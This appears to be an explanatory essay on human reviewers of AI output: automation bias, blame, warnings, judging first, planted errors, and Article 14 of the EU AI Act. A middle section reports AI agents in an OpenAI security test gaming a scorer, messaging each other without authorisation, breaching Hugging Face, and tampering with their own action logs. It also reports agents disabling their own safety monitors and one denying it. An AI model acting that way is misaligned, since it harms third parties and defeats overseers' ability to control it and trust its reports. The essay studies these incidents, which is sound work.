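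Blaming the reviewer too much can also cause harm. A radiologist who doubts an AI's warning may order another scan anyway, because overruling the AI would look bad in court. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the follow-up, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI and lead to anxiety and extra tests for patients. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of lawsuits as a source of stress.

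*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this link. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions, with results from a fake AI that was wrong on 12 of them. In one session they believed the AI's results would stay on file, and in another they believed the results would not. When the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan 86.0% of the time if they believed the result would stay on file and 80.5% if they believed it would not (p = 0.03). Without AI, they did so for 51.4% of the same X-rays.

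The AI's errors therefore had a much larger effect than the record did. The analysis covered only five radiologists and eight false alarms, so 5.5 percentage points amounts to about two decisions out of 40. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them, which may have weakened any effect of the record.

When the AI wrongly called a cancer patient's X-ray normal, radiologists missed 33.0% of cases if the AI's result was kept on file and 26.7% if it was not, a difference that was not significant. If both differences are real, keeping the result on file made radiologists agree with the AI more often in general, rather than flag more X-rays. That would be a problem for oversight, since an overseer has to disagree with the system to correct it.

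An earlier experiment suggests that agreeing with an AI can be the safer choice. According to HealthExec, a team led by Kevin Tobia of Georgetown University asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that participants considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the physician had followed the AI. These participants were also onlookers, so the experiment shows why a physician might defer to an AI, but not that physicians do so for this reason.

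Blame can also lead an organisation to fix the wrong thing. Killoran and Park propose treating blame as a clue to what failed. For example, complaints that nobody understands a system suggest poor transparency, while complaints that it overrides people suggest that its users have too little authority. They discuss a lawsuit alleging that the US insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care. The company denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. If so, investigators would need to find out what those reviewers saw and whether they could realistically disagree with the algorithm.

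In the triage experiments, how much people blamed the IT staff and the board depended on whether the system was well designed, but how much they blamed the nurse and the AI did not. This suggests that a hospital that looked only at blame for the nurse would learn little about the system. No study here followed an organisation from assigning blame to making repairs and then counted the errors its reviewers caught. But misplaced blame could lead to the wrong repair. In the claims office, if the model keeps searching an outdated policy and the insurer responds by retraining the manager, the model will keep returning the wrong clauses.

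## Reviewers who suspect bad intent

Most participants in these experiments assumed the machine was on their side or neutral. A reviewer may check very differently if she thinks the system is working against her. Suppose the claims manager has found eight wrong clauses, and each led to the refusal of a claim that should have been paid. She may wonder whether the model favours the insurer on purpose, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for saving money.

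### What suspicion consists of

Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, define suspicion of information technology as a temporary state rather than a temperament. A person in this state is uncertain, thinks more, and perceives that someone or something means harm.

A manager is suspicious in this sense when she thinks the model might be slanting its letters, cannot tell whether it is, and keeps looking for signs. If she is certain that it slants them, she distrusts it and can stop using it. If she only wonders why a clause is wrong and opens the policy to find out, she is troubleshooting.

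A reviewer who suspects that a hacker has tampered with the system attributes the bad intent to the hacker, not to the system.

Suspicion could make a reviewer look at more of the evidence, or it could only make her more willing to flag things. Researchers can use a questionnaire to tell whether people have become suspicious at all, and a companion article, *The Construct of Suspicion and How It Can Benefit Theories and Models* (2014), provides an early one.

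### Operators of vehicles under attack

*Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, a dissertation that builds on this theory, describes simulations in which US Air Force personnel supervised an unmanned vehicle that might come under cyberattack. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports results for ground vehicles with a "sentinel", which alerts the operator to a possible attack.

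When the sentinel gave no alert, operators still grew more suspicious. They looked for more information and took longer to respond, but their decisions varied widely. Gay and colleagues classed 17.2% of the responses as less desirable and 21.9% as overreliance. When the sentinel raised a false alarm, 95.3% of the responses were highly desirable.

These percentages match 11, 14 and 61 responses out of 64, so they are rough estimates. They suggest that suspicion makes people search but does not ensure that they decide correctly. Searching also adds to the operator's workload, and someone supervising several vehicles would have less time for the others. A false alert did not usually lead to a bad decision, perhaps because it gave operators one specific claim to check, or perhaps because recognising a false alarm is easier than finding an attack that nothing has flagged.

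The scenarios compared had different alerts, so the comparison cannot show whether thinking about an attacker changes how people check. Researchers could test this by giving every operator the same fault and telling half of them that a part was failing and the other half that somebody was interfering.

### What the agents in the July attack wanted

The suspected attackers in those simulations were people, but in July 2026 investigators had to ask about the motives of AI agents. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

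Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every apparent reason for joining.

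| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

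OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, puts more weight on the agents' search for answers, naming attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause. It also lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. But according to both accounts, many agents already had the correct answer and kept going because they had read that the scorer would check how they got it, and thought it would not count. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they could have submitted the answer and passed.

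The difference affects the remedy. If agents are mainly trying to get answers, developers can guard the answers better, but that would do little to stop agents that already have an answer and are trying to make sure it is graded well.

Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect the tags carefully. The model that did the tagging, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. According to a second AI analyst, the first might even have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. A human reviewer who assumes that a system has good reasons for its behaviour could make the same mistake.

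### Telling a goal from a malfunction

Replacing a broken part should end the error it causes. But a system with a goal is more likely to find another way to reach it, and to change its behaviour when the rewards change.

The claims manager could apply the first test. If refusals and payments were equally likely, eight random errors would all favour the insurer in only one of 256 cases. But a malfunction can also push every error in one direction, for example if the model searches an old policy with more exclusions. She could have someone replace the policy and see whether the errors stop. If the model keeps making them but gives different reasons, it becomes more plausible that it is aiming at refusals.

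OpenAI accidentally ran something like this test on its agents. In early July their activity caused an outage, and the security team closed one route they had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. Within about a day of the test restarting, agents in new runs were exchanging messages again. They could not have read the old ones, so the tendency must have come from the model or the task rather than from instructions in the earlier messages. OpenAI also found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

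The evidence about rewards is more mixed. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This fits the idea that agents cheat when honest success looks impossible. However, agents stop once they solve their task, so those that can't solve it have more time to come across the board. A better test would let some agents earn full credit by reporting that a task is broken. If they mainly want a passing grade, they should take that option and leave Hugging Face alone.

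The agents' false belief about the scorer is stronger evidence that they had a goal. They kept working after they had the answer because they thought it would fail scoring, which is hard to explain as a search that failed to stop. One agent also cancelled a plan to interfere with the scoring after judging that interfering was more likely to ruin its own result than to help.

OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. This finding is useful for prevention but doesn't show why the agents attacked, since new instructions could change a system's goal or avoid the conditions that trigger a fault.

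A system can also deceive in pursuit of a goal that isn't aimed at the reviewer. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always wrote about tampering as a way to fool the automated scorer, not people. A reviewer who asked only whether the agents were trying to deceive her might have decided they weren't and trusted a partly false record.

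Much of this evidence comes from the agents' reasoning text, which may not show what produced their behaviour. The evidence that the message board returned does not depend on that text. The investigators could not run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that the investigators therefore could not remove possible causes one at a time to see which mattered.

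### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two more cases, this time from coding work inside the company. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. The agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not.

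According to The Korea Times, OpenAI had not yet determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had warned that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Persistence can explain how an agent reaches a forbidden step, but not why it takes that step instead of stopping to ask.

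ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the second agent "denied" what it had done, while the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) adds that the agents "lied about it". Lying implies that the agent knew what it had done and wanted the programmer to believe otherwise, but an agent that had lost track of its earlier steps could have written the same false sentence.

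Repeating the tasks with small changes would help. If the alerts went through the chat app, the first agent may have followed its instructions too literally. In that case, it should leave the alerts on when told that they are allowed. For the second case, OpenAI could add a component that is as awkward to copy as the monitor but doesn't watch anything. An agent that drops both is probably careless, but one that repeatedly drops only the monitor seems to be avoiding it.

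### Chimpanzees, anecdotes and goals

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn researchers against reading too much intent into such cases. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In one well-known story, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may simply have been naming the water and then the bird, but some people thought she had invented a name for swans. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They want research on scheming to avoid these mistakes, for instance by using proper control conditions.

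The table of motives lacks such a control. Nearly every agent that joined the attack was interested in the scorer, but the agents that stayed out may have been just as interested, in which case that interest would not explain why the others joined. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack, which leaves at most about 50 for comparison.

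METR defends goal-based descriptions. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) concludes from models' reasoning text that the models know cheating goes against users' intentions "and cheat anyway". Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents partly by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond its limits and what it did to avoid detection. These ratings require judging what the agent knew, but they also separate accidental oversteps from concealed ones, which a reviewer would want to treat differently.

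Describing an AI in terms of its goals can also help people see that fixing one fault may not be enough. An internal OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. They fixed the security fault and restarted the tests. If they had thought of the agents as looking for any way to pass, they would have had more reason to expect a new route. This is only one case, though, and the pattern is easier to see in hindsight.

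Describing the mechanism of a failure can reveal other failures. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026) is a forum post about the problems OpenAI reported with its long-running model, written by a specialist in verification and validation (checking that a system meets its requirements). The writer observes that OpenAI's public account never traced the failure to the Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave. A later addition to the post says that the model broke two rules, and that OpenAI had tested one of them only in an easy form. An investigator can find this gap in testing without deciding what the model wanted.

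Reviewers can look for bad intent and also examine how training caused the behavior, because training can produce goals as well as faults. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate both the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment led to them.

### Who was blamed for the July attack

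OpenAI blamed both its models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Its monitors for reasoning text did not cover the tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitors.

Other people blamed the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness, and one LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI should therefore stop using the test. Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

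A court hearing a lawsuit over such an attack could decide whether the company's safeguards were adequate without deciding whether the agents had intentions. Evidence of goal-directed behaviour could even strengthen the case against the company, because if it knows its agents look for new routes, it has more reason to expect another breach.

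## Review procedures that change how many errors are caught

An insurer has little control over how its claims manager thinks of the model that drafts her letters, but it can choose what to tell her about the model and how she checks the drafts. Researchers have tested several such choices by planting errors and counting how many were caught.

### Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes

Adding a warning takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in a medical task. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and diagnosed a fictitious disease from whichever colour was more common. An AI's diagnosis appeared above each of the 60 samples and was wrong for ten, which all had the same mix of colours. The table shows how often participants misdiagnosed those ten.

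| Experiment | Message before the task | Misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about errors | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | 30% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
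| 3 | Same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy, but the students who read "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct". The "20% wrong" group differed significantly only from the students who read neither, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but made little difference in the third. Weighting the two results by their precision gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 1 to 16. The messages in the first experiment did not make students do worse on samples where the AI was right, although most of those samples were easy.

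In the third experiment, the AI's advice did far more harm on these samples than the warning could undo. A belief that the AI was infallible does not fully explain this kind of reliance. In the first experiment, students who had read nothing about errors followed the AI more than anyone else, yet they estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%.

A longer lesson about AI may make people reject more of its right answers without helping them catch more of its wrong ones. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their final school year eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. These students accepted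 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for students who had read only a short introduction, and rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%. Only the difference in rejecting right answers was statistically significant.

The experiment had so few students that the lesson could have cut overreliance by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by 13, so the result does not contradict the more hopeful findings for warnings. But a rough calculation gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4 after the lesson and 0.7 without it, so there is no sign that the lesson helped students tell good answers from bad. Students also didn't feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations, the part most relevant to catching errors. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports that training led people to get better advice from a chatbot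 but did not stop the chatbot from repeating their mistakes back to them.

Teaching reviewers about typical mistakes seems to work better than ordering them to check. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students monitored a simulated flight, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that gave six wrong instructions. Students taught about the mistakes people make with such aids followed an average of 2.6 of the six, compared with 3.8 after the usual training. Telling students that they must verify each instruction made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member. The result for the second crew member fits the evidence that people put less effort into checking after a partner has checked. The training about mistakes did not help students notice six other events that the aid failed to announce.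 A similar lesson might help the claims manager question a wrong clause but not notice a missing one.

Warnings may also work better when they are rare. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing people arguments against the AI's answer only when their trust in the AI was high reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Showing the arguments every time helped less. To copy this, an employer would need a way to tell when a reviewer's trust is high.

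### Who reviews, and how much work a correction takes

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Requiring the correction made people accept more wrong figures but reject fewer correct ones. It also slightly raised overall accuracy (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics.

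Having to supply the correction therefore seems to have raised people's threshold for flagging errors. An employer who fears missed errors more than false alarms should let reviewers flag a figure without fixing it, and accept that somebody will spend time on mistaken flags.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes a week before the task, so the task could not have shaped the answers. But four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, which gave anyone inclined to reject figures an advantage in accuracy. In an office where one figure in 50 is wrong, the same inclination would mostly produce false alarms. The experiment did not assign people to be sceptical, so it does not show that making reviewers more sceptical, or hiring sceptics, would improve a review.

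Reviewers can also be chosen for their knowledge of the subject. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers judged tutoring decisions with an AI's labels beside them. When the AI was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and online workers 76% of the time. Beck's participants caught 82% of spelling errors and 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of violations of the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Someone who knows the rules might catch more of these violations, but experts cost more, and the tutors still missed most of the AI's mistakes.

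### Making reviewers answerable

If reviewers check less because they feel less responsible, holding them accountable should lead them to check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students in a flight simulation checked an automated aid more, and made better decisions, when the experimenters held them responsible for their overall performance.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. This link may exist only because conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more.

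*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) later compared warning people about AI errors with telling them they were responsible for the decision. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. For each post, an AI dashboard had overrated two unsuitable applicants and underrated a suitable one. One group read that such systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Another read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

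The error warning made people check more, but the message about responsibility did not. People who read that message were still more likely to agree that they had checked the dashboard because they felt legally responsible, though they may have been repeating the instructions. Reviewers who say they feel responsible may therefore not check any more than their colleagues, which is a reason for caution about the idea that managers missed ALEX-3's errors because they felt less accountable.

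A related proposal is to name one person responsible for each AI agent, so that nobody can assume somebody else will answer for its mistakes. This is plausible and easy to adopt, but no experiment seems to have measured whether it changes the number of errors caught. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a trade article, says that many organisations have already named an executive for AI governance, and that doing so "does less than you might think". A named reviewer without enough time to check could also become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing.

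Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered an experiment that would separate the effects of three things an employer might change: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI. For now, monitoring has the best support, because in Cymek's experiment people who expected feedback on their own performance did not loaf.

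### Judging first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may start from it and adjust too little. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The 150 participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, and its rating in the last case contradicted the witness statements.

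In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the first group saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change their answers, only 43% were right. At least 17 of the 49 who had been right must have changed their answers. At the same step, 34% of the second group were right, and the difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

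Few people fully accepted the wrong rating. Most of those who ended up wrong chose "medium", as if compromising between the witnesses and the machine. A review procedure that offers only "approve" and "reject" would hide this uncertainty. Adding an "unsure" button could allow the case to be sent to somebody else.

Judging first also has a drawback when the AI is right. Only 35% of the people who judged first were right on their own in both cases where the AI was correct, compared with 63% of those who had seen its rating. Many of them would also resent the extra work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that push people to think before they accept an AI's advice. The designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

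### Changing or hiding the label

An employer can easily call the system a tool instead of an employee, but the expected gain is small because the role label made no detectable difference to most managers. An employer could also hide whether a person or an AI wrote the draft, though no trial seems to have tested this as a review procedure. Experiments that changed only the source label found a small effect among Greek teachers marking harshly graded work and none among people judging faces.

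Hiding the source would also take away useful information. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), software developers reported using about as many kinds of check on AI-written code changes as on human-written ones, but relying less on trust in the author and on the author's explanations. A reviewer who doesn't know whether a person or an AI wrote the code cannot make that adjustment.

### When skipping the check is rational

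All these measures assume that a reviewer who checks too little is making some kind of mistake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, show that she may simply be weighing costs and benefits. Once a worker has given a task to an AI, her gain from checking with effort s is

gain = (1 − p) × V × φ(s) − C(s)

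Here p is the AI's accuracy, V is the value to the worker of catching an error, minus the effort of redoing the task, φ(s) is her chance of catching an error, and C(s) is the cost of checking. With the paper's illustrative values, and her skill at checking and at the task both set to 0.5, V = 8, φ(s) = s/(1 + s) and C(s) = s.

If the AI is right 65% of the time, her best choice is an effort of about 0.67, which catches 40% of the errors. If it is right 95% of the time, the benefit of the first bit of effort is only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 times its burden, so she checks nothing. Her employer loses more from an error and bears only part of the burden of checking, so with the same values it would want her to make an effort of about 0.77 and catch 43%. The employer still has fewer missed errors than with the less accurate AI (5 in 100 tasks instead of 21), but it no longer has a working review.

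The formula has no term for what the worker thinks the machine is, so a new name for the machine could change her checking only through one of the formula's existing terms. Putting the source document next to each figure might help the employer more, because it makes checking easier. But Huang and colleagues warn that improving the AI or changing workers' incentives can make the outcome for the employer better or worse.

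The model doesn't show that real reviewers calculate like this. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a 75 pence bonus for accuracy, and it made no difference. But only the best tenth received the bonus, so it was worth about 7.5 pence to the average person.

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer behaved roughly as the model would suggest. It reviewed another AI's drafts for seeded errors after learning how common errors were. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three of every four reviews, and it checked more as the rate rose. Every time it looked up the line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors because it did not look.

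Planting errors in real work could address both problems. It gives reviewers more reason to look, because there are more errors to find, and it lets the employer measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. This could plausibly work for people who review AI drafts, but no workplace trial seems to have tested it. It also takes time, and any planted error that nobody removes stays in the finished work.

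### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

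The experiments on warnings suggest that awareness alone is a modest safeguard. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight is first a problem of organisational design, and then one of interface design.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should check which timetable is in force before relying on the later dates. Article 14 would not normally cover a tool that drafts internal budgets, but the people who check those budgets face the same problem.

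### A procedure for AI-drafted budgets

Suppose a finance manager receives 40 AI-drafted budgets a month, each with 50 lines. If about one line in 50 is wrong, the budgets contain about 40 wrong lines among 2,000. Her department could organise the review as follows.

1. The department calls the drafter a budgeting tool and describes its usual mistakes with each batch. Skitka's training experiment supports describing typical mistakes, while the plain name rests on one small subgroup of managers. The department also tells her to expect about 40 wrong lines this month, because "2% wrong" might persuade her that checking isn't worth the effort. Nobody has tested that wording.

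2. Before opening a draft, the manager writes down her own figures for the total and the three largest lines. Agudo's experiments support judging first. Because people abandoned good judgments once they saw the AI's answer, software compares her figures with the draft and sends any large gap to a colleague, whatever she now thinks. That safeguard is untested. Limiting the step to four figures keeps the cost down.

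3. She checks ten lines in each budget against their sources, five that she chooses and five that the software picks at random. The random lines guard against looking only where a person would slip. A link beside each line opens its source, which lowers the cost of checking in Huang's model. Both measures are plausible but untested.

4. She flags a doubtful line with one click, and somebody else works out the right figure. Beck's experiment supports this if the department can tolerate more false alarms. She also has a short checklist of budgeting rules, since Beck's participants missed most of the errors that broke a rule. But those participants already had the rules on screen, so a checklist may not be enough without training.

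5. A colleague rereads a sample of the budgets, including some that the manager approved unchanged, without seeing her flags. In Cymek and Manzey's experiments, hiding the first checker's verdicts stopped the second from loafing. The cost is a second person's time.

6. The department plants 20 wrong lines a month at random, keeps a list so that it can remove them, and tells each reviewer how many she caught. Cymek's monitoring experiment supports individual feedback, but planting errors in budgets is untested.

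If the manager catches 8 of the 20 planted errors, her recall is 40%. If she also finds 16 real errors, the department can estimate that the budgets contained 40 real errors (16 / 0.40) and that she missed 24 of them. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. With only 20 planted errors, her true recall could be from about 22% to 61%, which would put the number of real errors between 26 and 73. Three months of similar results would narrow that range to about 30 to 56 a month.
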